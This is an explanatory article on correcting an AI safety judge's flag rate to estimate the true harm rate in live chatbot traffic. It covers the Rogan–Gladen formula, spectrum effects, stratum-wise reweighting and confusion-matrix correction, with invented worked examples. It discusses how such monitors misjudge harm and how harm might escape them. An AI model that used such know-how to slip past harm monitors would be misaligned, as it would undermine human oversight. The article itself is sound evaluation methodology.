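# Reweighting an AI judge's accuracy, stratum by stratum, to the cases seen in deployment

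## Why a judge's measured accuracy depends on the cases it is tested on

An AI judge is a language model or smaller classifier that takes a conversation or a single response and either flags it or doesn't. Companies that run chatbots use judges to look for harm in more text than any human team could read. Sometimes the judge's verdict decides what happens to one conversation. Often, though, a team wants to use the verdicts to estimate the harm rate, which is the fraction of all live conversations that a human reviewer would label harmful.

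We cannot answer that question from millions of judge verdicts on live traffic, because the judge makes mistakes, and human labels on live traffic are scarce. If one conversation in a hundred is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten harmful ones, too few to measure how often the judge misses harm. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a live mental-health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly drawn conversations. The study reports only an upper bound on the rate at which the whole safety pipeline missed risk, calculated as three divided by the sample size, or 0.5%.

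Teams usually build a validation set that contains plenty of harm, perhaps drawn from user complaints or from testers who try to provoke bad answers, and have people label every item. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, treat the combination of many judge verdicts and few human labels as a classical measurement-error problem. A validation set enriched with harm can look very different from the cases seen in deployment. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tests detectors of psychological risk factors in chatbot responses. Its LLM judge flagged 21.5% of responses in material enriched with positive cases, but 0.4% in WildChat, a broad sample of chatbot conversations. Reviewers checked the positive predictions and put the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) at 88.4%. Estimating how common risky responses were, or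 what share of them the judge caught, would have required labels on a representative sample of all responses, which the study did not have.

### From a flag rate to a harm rate

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy on a validation set. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful items the judge flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of benign items it leaves unflagged. Both terms come from medical testing, where Yerushalmy introduced them in 1947, according to Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*. An invented set of 1,000 items shows the arithmetic.

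| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 475 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

The judge flags 450 of the 500 harmful cases, a sensitivity of 90%, and clears 475 of the 500 harmless cases, a specificity of 95%. Each rate is calculated from only one of these groups, so making half the test set harmful does not in itself distort either rate.

Flags in live traffic come from two places. Write π for the harm rate and q for the flag rate, the fraction of all items that the judge flags. Harmful items contribute π·Se to the flag rate and benign items contribute (1 − π)(1 − Sp). Adding them up and solving for π takes two lines:

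q = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = π(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The second line is the Rogan–Gladen correction. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) pointed out that the rate of positive tests is a bad estimate of a disease's prevalence, and showed how to adjust it. Suppose the judge in the table flags 6.7% of live traffic. The corrected harm rate is 0.017/0.85, or 2.0%, so nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms.

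*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to LLM judges. It shows that the raw flag rate overstates harm when the true harm rate is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), and understates it above that threshold. For this judge, the threshold is one third.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, uses data from 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey who had a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, which gave a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. When a condition is rare, the precision of the corrected prevalence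 depends heavily on how precisely the false-alarm rate is known.

The formula fails when Se = 1 − Sp, because a judge that flags harmful and benign items equally often gives no information about harm. It can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the table had flagged 4% of live traffic, the corrected harm rate would be −1.2%. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of benign items, and flags harmful ones even more often, should flag at least 5% of all traffic. Chance can produce such a result in a small sample. Edwards and colleagues note that validation data can also produce one if they do not apply to the population under study.

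That last possibility is the serious one because the correction takes Se and Sp from the validation set and assumes that they hold in deployment, although it lets the harm rate differ between the validation set and live traffic. Lee and colleagues require the probability of each verdict, given the true label, to be the same in both datasets. They motivate this condition by the common practice of running the same judge with the same prompt on both. That practice doesn't guarantee the condition holds, because an unchanged judge can have a different sensitivity on a different set of harmful conversations.

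### Clear-cut cases and borderline cases

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the patients it is tested on. An older view, which *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (2017) attributes to Ledley and Lusted, held that sensitivity and specificity depend on the disease and not on the population. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978) that tests look better on clear-cut cases. They argued that a study may overrate a test unless it includes a broad enough range of patients both with and without the disease. Their two examples, the carcinoembryonic antigen test and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, both disappointed doctors after early optimism. Broader samples, together with readings of the test made independently of the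 diagnosis, might have prevented both disappointments. A change in sensitivity or specificity that comes from a change in the cases is now called a spectrum effect.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's accuracy depends on who is tested. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and a cut-off divides the ill from the well. A test measures a person's place on that continuum with some error, and a modest error changes the result only for someone near the cut-off. The number of mistakes therefore depends on how many people are near the cut-off.

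The same reasoning applies to a judge. Suppose that every conversation has a severity, that reviewers call it harmful above some line, and that the judge flags it when a score that imperfectly tracks severity exceeds a threshold. A conversation in which a user names a target and asks how to build a bomb scores so far above the threshold that no ordinary error will bring it below. Teasing that has just turned into harassment scores close to the threshold, so a small error is enough to make the judge miss it. Among benign conversations, a request for a bread recipe scores near zero, but a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a painkiller and a novelist's poisoning scene both score just below the threshold, where a small upward error produces a false flag.

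A judge that returns only yes or no can also have a score of this kind. *Beyond Simulations* ran its judge four times on each conversation, and its validation counted a conversation as positive if at least three runs flagged it. The number of flags is a crude score with a threshold of three.

Look-alike cases cause errors in addition to the random error near a cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues also note that few medical markers are specific to one disease. For example, B type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, may also rise in renal failure. Similarly, a judge may mistake benign talk about dangerous subjects for harmful talk because the two share vocabulary. The judge's sensitivity therefore depends on how severe the harmful cases are, and its specificity on how many of the benign cases resemble harmful ones. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic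 test* (2009) makes the same distinction for diseases.

A stratum is a group of items that share a feature, such as severity, harm category or prompt type. Case mix is how a population's items divide among the strata, and harmful and benign items each have their own case mix. Suppose the validation set in the table above breaks down as follows, and live traffic has a quite different case mix.

| Stratum | Items in validation set | Flagged by judge | Share of harmful (or benign) items in live traffic |
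|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant harm | 400 | 392 (98%) | 20% of harmful |
| Mild harm | 100 | 58 (58%) | 80% of harmful |
| Benign, dangerous subject | 400 | 24 (6%) | 5% of benign |
| Benign, ordinary subject | 100 | 1 (1%) | 95% of benign |

The judge's accuracy within each stratum is the same in the validation set and in live traffic. But its overall sensitivity falls from 90% in the validation set to 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 58%, or 66%, in live traffic, while its specificity rises from 95% to 98.75%. With these values and the same flag rate of 6.7%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a harm rate of 8.4%, about four times the earlier estimate of 2.0%. Changing the sensitivity alone would have raised the estimate only to 2.8%. The rest of the increase comes from the 3.75-point rise in specificity, which has a large effect because most of the traffic is benign.

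Nothing about the uncorrected answer would have alerted the team. A harm rate of 2.0% looks entirely reasonable.

This invented shift follows the pattern that Usher-Smith and colleagues describe as typical, in which a test developed where a disease is common loses sensitivity and gains specificity where the disease is rarer. Both changes make the corrected harm rate too low if the team keeps using the old accuracies. But prevalence affects accuracy only through changes in the case mix. Adding more harmful items to a validation set, in the same proportions of blatant and mild, does not change sensitivity. Accuracy can also change while prevalence stays the same. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues with prevalence fixed at 20%, sensitivity rose from 85% to 98% and specificity from 95% to 99% when a single bell-shaped distribution of the underlying trait was replaced by a two-humped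 one that left fewer people near the cut-off.

Measured specificity can also be too high if the benign cases in the validation set are too easy. The course text *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which sample the sick and the healthy separately tend to pick subjects whose status is more clear-cut than in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms. One study takes infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. Another tests the general population and finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If one patient in ten has the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first study's figures and 50% on the second's. A validation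 set that takes its harmful items from deliberate attacks and its benign items from everyday chat has a design very similar to the first study's.

### "Effect" or "bias"

Much of the literature calls the phenomenon "spectrum bias", although Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use that phrase. In *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, Mulherin and Miller (2002) proposed "spectrum effect" instead. Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer that term, because variation between groups is inherent in how tests work. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) gives another reason: an estimate from a narrow range of patients is valid for those patients. The 90% in the example above is likewise correct for the cases it was measured on, and the error lies in applying it to other traffic.

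Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define a spectrum effect as any variation in sensitivity (Se) or specificity (Sp) between groups. They call it a spectrum bias if the likelihood ratios vary as well. The positive likelihood ratio, Se/(1 − Sp), measures how far a positive result should raise the odds of disease. The distinction is useful to a doctor interpreting one patient's result. It is less useful for estimating a harm rate, because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses Se and Sp themselves and can give a wrong estimate when they vary, even if the positive likelihood ratio stays the same.

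### Measuring by stratum

One way to avoid the problem is to label a simple random sample of live traffic. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that with such a sample, overall error rates give prevalence estimates with little bias, even if the errors vary with case characteristics. They conclude that with any other kind of validation data, a valid estimate has to take those characteristics into account. A harm-rich validation set needs this adjustment because it is not a simple random sample of traffic.

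The proposed remedy is to measure sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) separately in each stratum, then weight them to match the mix of cases in live traffic. Mulherin and Miller recommended stratified estimates for medical tests and warned that sample size limits how finely the data can be divided. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type may affect a judge differently in the two datasets, and they suggest correcting within each group and then aggregating as future work. Weighting the sensitivities requires knowing how harmful items are distributed across the strata, which nobody observes directly in live traffic.

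Even correct weights do not guarantee that accuracy within a stratum is stable, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. In that study of online forums, LLM labellers' errors followed the structure of the conversation, so comments addressing someone as "you" falsely appeared to cause escalation. Correcting for validated error rates did not fix the result. The study did not find the bias in chatbot dialogues, and it examined a pattern within conversations, not an overall rate, so it is only indirect evidence about harm rates. Still, a stratum labelled "mild harm" covers a range of severities. If the mild cases in live traffic lie closer to the threshold than those in the validation set, the judge will miss more of them, and changing the weights will not reveal the drop in accuracy.

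## How stratum accuracies combine into a deployment estimate

Suppose for now that a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity in each stratum of its validation set also hold in live traffic. Its overall sensitivity in deployment is then a weighted average of the stratum sensitivities. Each stratum's share of traffic is easy to count from the logs, but it is usually the wrong weight for sensitivity, and using it can cause a large error when harm is rare.

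### The right weights

Pick a live item at random. It falls in stratum k with probability w_k, the traffic share. It both falls there and is harmful with probability w_k·π_k, where π_k is the harm rate within the stratum. The judge flags a fraction Se_k of those harmful items. Overall sensitivity is the flagged fraction of all harmful items, so adding up over the strata and dividing gives

Se = Σ w_k·π_k·Se_k / Σ w_k·π_k

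The same steps for benign items give the overall specificity:

Sp = Σ w_k·(1 − π_k)·Sp_k / Σ w_k·(1 − π_k)

The first formula divides by the overall harm rate π, so each Se_k has weight w_k·π_k/π, the fraction of all harmful items that fall in stratum k. In the second formula, the weight on each Sp_k is the fraction of all benign items that fall in stratum k.

The mix of harmful cases across strata is hard to estimate. The team can count role-play conversations from logs, but can't tell from those counts what share of harmful cases are role play. That would require the harm rate in each stratum, and those rates are what the team set out to estimate. The mix of benign cases is much easier to estimate. If 98% of traffic is benign, benign cases are spread across the strata in nearly the same way as all cases, so traffic shares are close to the right weights for specificity.

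*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for medical prediction models, with any set of patient characteristics in place of strata. The sensitivity in a target population is an average over that population, with each person weighted by their probability of having the disease, given their characteristics. The paper takes those probabilities from studies in which the disease status is known. A team that copied this step would take π_k from its validation set, and the values would be wrong if that set were enriched with harmful items. For example, a natural way to build a balanced test is to make half the items in every stratum harmful. The π_k are then all equal and cancel from the formula, which leaves the average weighted by traffic share.

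### A worked example

Consider an invented chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The harm rates are known here only because the example is invented.

| Stratum | Traffic share w_k | Harm rate π_k | Se_k | Sp_k | Share of all harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requests | 5% | 20% | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Fiction and role play | 15% | 4% | 60% | 95% | 30% |
| Everything else | 80% | 0.5% | 50% | 99% | 20% |

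The products w_k·π_k are 1.0%, 0.6% and 0.4% of traffic, so the overall harm rate is 2.0%. Explicit requests make up 5% of the traffic and half of the harm. The overall sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.755, and the overall specificity is 0.980.

The flag rate in each stratum is π_k·Se_k + (1 − π_k)(1 − Sp_k). For explicit requests, harmful items contribute 0.19 and benign ones 0.08, for a flag rate of 27%. The rate is 7.2% for fiction and 1.245% for everything else. Weighting these rates by traffic share gives an overall flag rate of 3.426%, which the team would see in its logs.

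What harm rate does the team get from that flag rate? It depends on which averages go into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

| Weights used for the averages | Se | Sp | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mix for Se, benign mix for Sp | 0.755 | 0.980 | 2.0% |
| Traffic shares for both | 0.5375 | 0.9795 | 2.7% |
| Validation set's own mix | 0.87 | 0.947 | −2.3% |

The last row uses a validation set in which 80% of the harmful items are explicit requests and 10% come from each of the other two strata, while the benign items are split equally among the three. This set overstates how well the judge catches harm, because explicit requests are easy to catch. It also overstates the judge's false-alarm rate, because only a third of the benign items are ordinary conversation, compared with about four fifths in live traffic. The implied false-alarm rate of 5.3% exceeds the overall flag rate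 of 3.4%, so the corrected harm rate is negative, and a team that saw this would at least know that something had gone wrong.

The sensitivity in the second row is more than 20 points too low, though nothing in the row looks wrong. "Everything else" holds 80% of the traffic and only 20% of the harm, so weighting by traffic share gives 80% of the weight to the stratum where the judge does worst. The specificity is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, as expected when nearly all traffic is benign.

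The correct sensitivity exceeds the traffic-weighted one by the covariance of π_k and Se_k across traffic, divided by π. (The covariance is the traffic-weighted average of the product of π_k's deviation from its mean and Se_k's deviation from its mean.) The covariance here is only 0.00435, but dividing it by π = 0.02 gives a gap of 0.2175. Coincidences aside, the gap disappears only if every stratum has the same harm rate or the same sensitivity, and in the second case there was no reason to stratify sensitivity.

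The covariance is probably positive in many applications. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (Weisenthal and Chowdhry, 2025) notes that more severe disease is often easier to detect. If the strata with the most harm also contain the most blatant harm, traffic weighting understates sensitivity and so overstates the harm rate. But a stratum could also have a high harm rate because users there have found a way to hide harm from the judge, in which case traffic weighting would overstate sensitivity and understate the harm rate.

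### The same arithmetic on real patients

The French smear-test data that Elie and Coste analysed make it possible to check the weights, because all 1,781 women had a reference examination as well as the smear. The smear caught 95% of disease in women who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV) and 64% in women who tested negative. The HPV-positive women were 30% of the sample but 282 of the 355 diseased women. Elie and Coste also split the same women by clinic setting and by age. For each split, one can average the two published sensitivities in either way:

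| Women divided by | Average weighted by diseased women | Average weighted by all women |
|---|---|---|
| HPV result | 89% | 73% |
| Screening or referral clinic | 88% | 76% |
| Age under 35, or 35 and over | 88% | 89% |

Weighting each stratum's sensitivity by its number of diseased women gives the test's overall sensitivity whether the women are split by age, HPV status or clinic setting, apart from rounding in the published figures. Weighting by all women gives three different answers. Only the answer for age is nearly right, because the two age groups had sensitivities of 89% and 88%, so the weights hardly mattered. The other two splits separate women with very different disease rates (53% against 6% for HPV status, and 62% against 5% for clinic setting), and in both the smear was more sensitive where disease was more common.

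### Correcting within each stratum

There is a way round the unknown weights. The flag rate in each stratum is visible, so the team can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction inside each stratum and only then combine:

π_k = (q_k + Sp_k − 1) / (Se_k + Sp_k − 1)

π = Σ w_k·π_k

Every quantity on the right-hand side of the first line comes from the validation set or the logs. The second line weights by traffic share, which is correct here because a harm rate is a fraction of all items. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) estimates the same sum for surveys that sample each stratum of a population separately.

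For explicit requests the correction gives (0.27 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85, or 20%. For fiction it gives 0.022/0.55, or 4%, and for everything else 0.00245/0.49, or 0.5%. Weighted by the traffic shares, these add up to an overall harm rate of 2.0%. The team can then calculate the case mix of harmful items, since each stratum's share of the harm is w_k·π_k/π. That mix gives an overall sensitivity of 0.755, so the judge misses about a quarter of the harm in live traffic. The procedure doesn't use this overall sensitivity to find the harm rate. Putting the correct overall averages into a single Rogan–Gladen formula would give the same 2.0%, but the team would already need the harm rate to calculate those averages.

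*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that also reweights strata, but to correct for an unrepresentative sample rather than for a test whose accuracy varies between strata. People who volunteer for an antibody survey may differ from the general population, so the method weights each stratum's positive-test rate by its census share. It then corrects the reweighted rate once, with a single sensitivity and specificity for everybody. A judge that reads all live traffic already has the right overall flag rate, so this reweighting would leave it at 3.426%.

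An estimate can also use a separate flag rate for each stratum and a single accuracy shared by all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this, using GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar. A calibration set of 164 pairs put GPT-5.4's sensitivity at 0.871 and its specificity at 0.968, and the study used those two values to correct the rate for each type of pair. The stated limitation is that both values must be constant across all 65,704 pairs.

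In the chatbot example, using a shared accuracy for all strata makes the estimates for individual strata badly wrong. Even with the correct overall values of 0.755 and 0.980, the estimated harm rate is 34% for explicit requests (the true rate is 20%), 7.1% for fiction (4%) and −1.0% for everything else (0.5%). The traffic-weighted total is still 2.0%, because the formula is linear in the flag rate and the errors cancel. If the team replaces the impossible −1.0% with zero, however, the total rises to 2.8%.

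Replacing impossible estimates is common. The reviewer study sets an estimate to zero when the flag rate falls below 1 − Sp, and Rosin and colleagues truncate all their estimates to lie between 0 and 1. This matters little for a single overall estimate, but with many strata it biases the total upward. A stratum with almost no harm will often produce a slightly negative estimate by chance, and clipping raises that estimate to zero without lowering the ones that are too high by chance. A team that wants an unbiased total should add up the unclipped values first.

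Weisenthal and Chowdhry discuss the corresponding error for a single patient. A doctor calculates the probability of a blood clot in the leg from the patient's symptoms, then updates it with an ultrasound result, using published sensitivity and specificity figures that aren't specific to patients with those symptoms. They call this an information mismatch. In the chatbot example, a flagged explicit request has a 70% chance of being harmful, but combining the stratum's 20% harm rate with the judge's overall accuracy would give 91%. A team that uses verdicts to act on individual conversations, as well as to count them, therefore has a second reason to keep the stratum accuracies separate.

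### Strata with little harm

The sum should include every stratum, even those where a correction is least reliable. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a language model to look for documented pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, where such cases occur about once in a thousand. At that prevalence, a specificity of 99.9% would produce about as many false positives as true cases. The study therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only within the stratum of "hits", where the apparent prevalence was about a thousand times higher. It used 174 human-checked narratives to estimate a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 1.000 within that stratum.

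That is a sensible way to get a stable number, but it corrects only for the hits. If the chatbot team corrected only explicit requests and fiction, and counted the remaining traffic as free of harm, it would report 1.6% and miss a fifth of the harm. The omitted stratum has a harm rate of only 0.5%, but it makes up most of the traffic.

Including that stratum requires a very accurate measurement of its specificity. If the team measured it as 98% instead of 99%, the overall estimate would fall from 2.0% to 0.3%. Measuring the stratum's sensitivity as 51% instead of 50% would change the overall estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In the derivatives that Lee and colleagues give for the Rogan–Gladen formula, an error in specificity counts in proportion to 1 − π and an equal error in sensitivity in proportion to π, where π is the harm rate. At a harm rate of 0.5%, the error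 in specificity therefore matters 199 times as much. This makes the estimate depend more on human labels for benign items in the largest stratum than on any other labels.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, find the same imbalance for their own method, which also ends with the sum Σ w_k·π_k. They estimate each stratum's harm rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together by maximum likelihood, rather than measuring accuracy first and correcting afterwards, and they keep sensitivity and the false-alarm rate within ranges learned from the human labels. With few labels, the stratified version reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested. However, their likelihood assumes that the human-labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population with the same harm rate. A team that has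 deliberately over-sampled harmful items for its validation set therefore could not use the method unchanged.

### When there are too many strata

Combining prompt type, subject, language and conversation length can easily produce several hundred strata, and a validation set of a few thousand items will leave some of them empty, with no measured accuracy. Rosin and colleagues face a similar gap when nobody from some demographic group takes part in a survey. One option they describe is to drop the missing groups and estimate prevalence for the remaining ones, which changes what is being estimated. The other is to predict the missing rates with a regression model fitted to the groups that did take part. This still estimates prevalence for the whole population, but it relies on the model being right.

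Regression works for accuracy too. Elie and Coste modelled the smear result as a function of disease status, the women's characteristics and the interactions between them, so that one equation gave a sensitivity and a specificity for any combination of characteristics. The model also helped them discard smoking, European origin and education, which each seemed to affect the smear's accuracy when examined alone but dropped out once the model included HPV status, age and clinic setting. Similarly, a team might find that language no longer affects a judge's accuracy once the model includes prompt type, and could then merge the language strata.

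### Severity has no traffic share

Reweighting requires a team to sort live items into strata before anyone knows which ones are harmful. This is easy for prompt type, but a team cannot do it for severity, which may well be the feature that affects sensitivity most. A benign conversation has no severity, so "mild harm" has no countable share of traffic and no flag rate of its own. Harm categories have the same problem if they describe the kind of harm done. A team can use the subject of the conversation instead, since a benign question about medicines and a harmful one have the same subject.

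Return to the judge that flags 98% of blatant harm, 58% of mild harm, 1.25% of benign live traffic and 6.7% of live traffic overall. Write π_b and π_m for the fractions of all traffic that are blatantly and mildly harmful. Then

0.067 = 0.98·π_b + 0.58·π_m + 0.0125·(1 − π_b − π_m)

This is one equation with two unknown rates. The harm rate is 5.6% if all the harm is blatant and 9.6% if it is all mild, and every mixture in between fits the flag rate equally well. Running the judge on ten times as much traffic would measure the 6.7% flag rate more precisely but would not narrow this range. Splitting the traffic by prompt type would not narrow it either, because each new stratum adds one equation and two unknowns.

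One workaround is to assume a ratio of blatant to mild harm. The earlier estimate of 8.4% was based on a ratio of one to four. But this ratio is part of the case mix of harmful items, and the team can't estimate it from the validation set if they chose how many blatant examples to include.

### A proxy that every item has

A better solution is to find a feature that correlates with severity but also occurs in benign items. HPV status is such a feature in the smear data. Elie and Coste describe high-risk HPV as a marker of lesion severity, yet a woman can have the virus without a lesion, and 255 of the HPV-positive women were free of disease. A clinic can therefore count HPV-positive women without examining anyone for cancer. Lesion grade would not allow this, because healthy women have no lesion to grade.

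For chatbot traffic, the proxy might be whether the user names a real person, asks for quantities, or has already been refused in the same conversation. Each of these features is either present or absent in every item, so the team can measure the traffic share, flag rate, sensitivity, and specificity of each resulting stratum. The stratum-wise correction then works as before. The proxy can't completely separate mild from blatant harm, so each stratum's sensitivity still depends on the mix of the two.

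Shen and colleagues form their strata from the judge's own confidence, which is also already available for every item. This causes a problem when the confidence is a harm score and the verdict is whether that score exceeds a threshold. In a stratum where every score exceeds the threshold, the judge flags everything, harmful or not, so Se_k is 1, Sp_k is 0, and the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero. The flag rate in that stratum gives no information about harm, which only human labels can provide. A confidence measure that does not determine the verdict avoids the problem.

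### A graded verdict

The other option is to have the judge answer "no harm", "mild" or "blatant" instead of yes or no. The shares of live items that receive each verdict add up to one, so the team has two independent observed numbers to match its two unknown rates.

The validation set must now provide a confusion matrix, which records how often items of each true kind receive each verdict. The matrix below is invented, but its totals match those of the yes/no judge above. Counting both kinds of flag, the judge flags 98% of blatant harm, 58% of mild harm and 1.25% of benign items.

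| Judge's verdict | Benign items | Mildly harmful items | Blatantly harmful items | Share of live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 98.75% | 42% | 2% | 93.30% |
| Mild | 1.15% | 50% | 18% | 4.71% |
| Blatant | 0.10% | 8% | 80% | 1.99% |

Each row gives an equation. For the last two rows they are

0.0471 = 0.0115·(1 − π_m − π_b) + 0.50·π_m + 0.18·π_b

0.0199 = 0.0010·(1 − π_m − π_b) + 0.08·π_m + 0.80·π_b

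Solving them gives a mild harm rate of 6.7% and a blatant harm rate of 1.7%, for a total of 8.4%. The total flag rate is the same 6.7% as before, when the total harm rate could have been anywhere from 5.6% to 9.6%. Knowing how the flags divide between the two grades is enough to reduce that range to a single estimate, without assuming a ratio of mild to blatant harm.

Lee and colleagues give the general form. Let M be the confusion matrix, with one column for each true category. Let v be the list of verdict shares in live traffic, and let π now be the list of true category shares. Then v = M·π, so the estimate is π = M⁻¹·v. With two categories, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

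The inverse exists only if no column of M is a linear combination of the others. Suppose ten mild items produced, on average, the same verdicts as six blatant items and four benign ones. The team could not then tell an increase in mild harm from an increase in the other two categories in that ratio, however many verdicts it collected. A judge that uses "mild" mostly as a hedge between "blatant" and "no harm" comes close to this. The extra grade is useful only to the extent that the judge can recognise mild harm.

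Lee and colleagues tested the matrix correction on simulated paper reviews with six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", using a simulated judge that favoured the middle grades. Of 1,000 items, 250 were truly "weak accept"; the judge's raw labels gave an average count of 312, and the correction reduced it to 265. For "strong reject", with 50 true cases, the correction changed the average from 40 to 54. Lee and colleagues report improvement in every category, but their averages show none for "strong accept", which also had 50 true cases and went from 43 to 57. The simulation ran only ten times, so this may be due to chance. The correction also made the estimates for rare grades less precise; the standard error for "strong accept" rose from 1.1 to 3.7.

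A harm-rich validation set helps here because each column of the matrix describes items of one true kind. A team can add as many blatant examples as it likes without distorting the column, provided they resemble the blatant harm in live traffic. But more grades mean more entries to estimate, and Shen and colleagues leave a graded version of their method to future work. If the judge only answers yes or no, the number of times it flags an item over repeated runs can serve as the grade.

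Lee and colleagues suggest merging categories that have too few examples before correcting. They also suggest giving the matrix a simpler structure, for instance by assuming that the judge is never off by more than one or two grades. Merging requires caution when the categories are levels of severity. If mild and blatant harm share a column, the entries in that column depend on the ratio of mild to blatant cases, so the correction again requires knowing that ratio, which the graded verdict was meant to make unnecessary.

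## Which probabilities must stay the same between validation and deployment

To correct the flag rate within each stratum, a team applies Se_k and Sp_k from the validation set to live traffic. It could carry over different numbers instead, and published methods differ in which ones they use. Each choice rests on a transport assumption, which is that some probability is the same in the validation set and in deployment. With identical data, the choice can change the estimated harm rate more than tenfold.

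In the fiction and role-play stratum, the judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 7.2% of live conversations. Suppose the validation set has 1,000 conversations from this stratum, which the team picked so that half are harmful.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 25 | 325 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

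### Three assumptions about one table

| Assumption | What is the same within the stratum | What can shift | Harm rate π_k in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stable table | Label and verdict jointly: all four cells, as shares of the total | Only the traffic shares of the strata | The validation harm rate |
| (b) Stable accuracy | The verdict given the label: Se_k and Sp_k | Also the share of items that are harmful | (q_k + Sp_k − 1) / (Se_k + Sp_k − 1) |
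| (c) Stable predictive values | The label given the verdict: the harmful share of flagged items and of unflagged items | Also the share of items that the judge flags | q_k × harmful share of flagged items + (1 − q_k) × harmful share of unflagged items |

If the whole table is stable, half of live fiction conversations are harmful, because half of the validation ones are. If accuracy is stable, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0.022/0.55, or 4%. If the predictive values are stable, the estimate uses the table's rows, where 300/325 (92.3%) of flagged conversations and 200/675 (29.6%) of unflagged ones are harmful. Applying these shares to a flag rate of 7.2% gives 0.072 × 0.923 + 0.928 × 0.296, or about 34%.

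If a stratum's table stays the same between validation and deployment, so do the judge's accuracy and predictive values in that stratum. Conversely, if both the accuracy and the predictive values stay the same, so does the table, unless the judge is perfect. This is because the odds of harm among flagged items equal the odds of harm in the stratum multiplied by Se_k/(1 − Sp_k), so the harm rate must also stay the same. A team that expects the harm rate to differ therefore can't assume both are stable as a precaution.

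Wu and Resnick (2024) point out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that, for text classifiers that output a score, assuming stable accuracy amplifies any change in the classifier's output, while assuming stable predictive values dampens it. In the fiction stratum, the flag rate is 25.3 points lower in live traffic than in the validation set. The estimated harm rate therefore falls by 46 points if accuracy is assumed stable, and by 16 points if predictive values are. Even if the judge flagged nothing in live traffic, assuming stable predictive values would give a harm rate of 29.6%.

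The choice of assumption matters less with a better classifier, as Wu and Resnick also note. If the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, the same flag rate of 7.2% would give an estimate of 6.3% under stable accuracy and 8.1% under stable predictive values. The estimates still differ when the classifier is imperfect. Wu and Resnick calibrated a classifier on labelled comments from August 2021 and used it to estimate the share of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for each week of 2022. Different estimation techniques gave a range of answers for each platform and week.

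### Estimators that carry over the whole table

Steingrimsson and colleagues give a formula for sensitivity in a target population. Their studies record the outcome but their sample from the target population does not, so they assume that patients with the same characteristics have the same probability of the outcome in the studies as in the target population. They also assume that every combination of characteristics found in the target population can occur in at least one study.

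In the terms of an AI judge, let x be an item's features, let f be 1 if the judge flags the item and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if not. Let m(x) be the probability that an item with features x is harmful, which the team estimates from validation labels. The overall sensitivity in live traffic is the share of items that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the share that are harmful. The team doesn't know which live items are harmful, so it replaces each unknown y with m(x):

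Se = Σ_live f·m(x) / Σ_live m(x)

This step uses both assumptions. The first makes the validation probability m(x) correct for live items, and the second ensures that there are validation data to estimate it from. The formula also requires x to determine the verdict. In the medical papers it does, because x contains all the prediction model's inputs. For a given x, f is therefore fixed, and the probability that an item is harmful and flagged is f times m(x).

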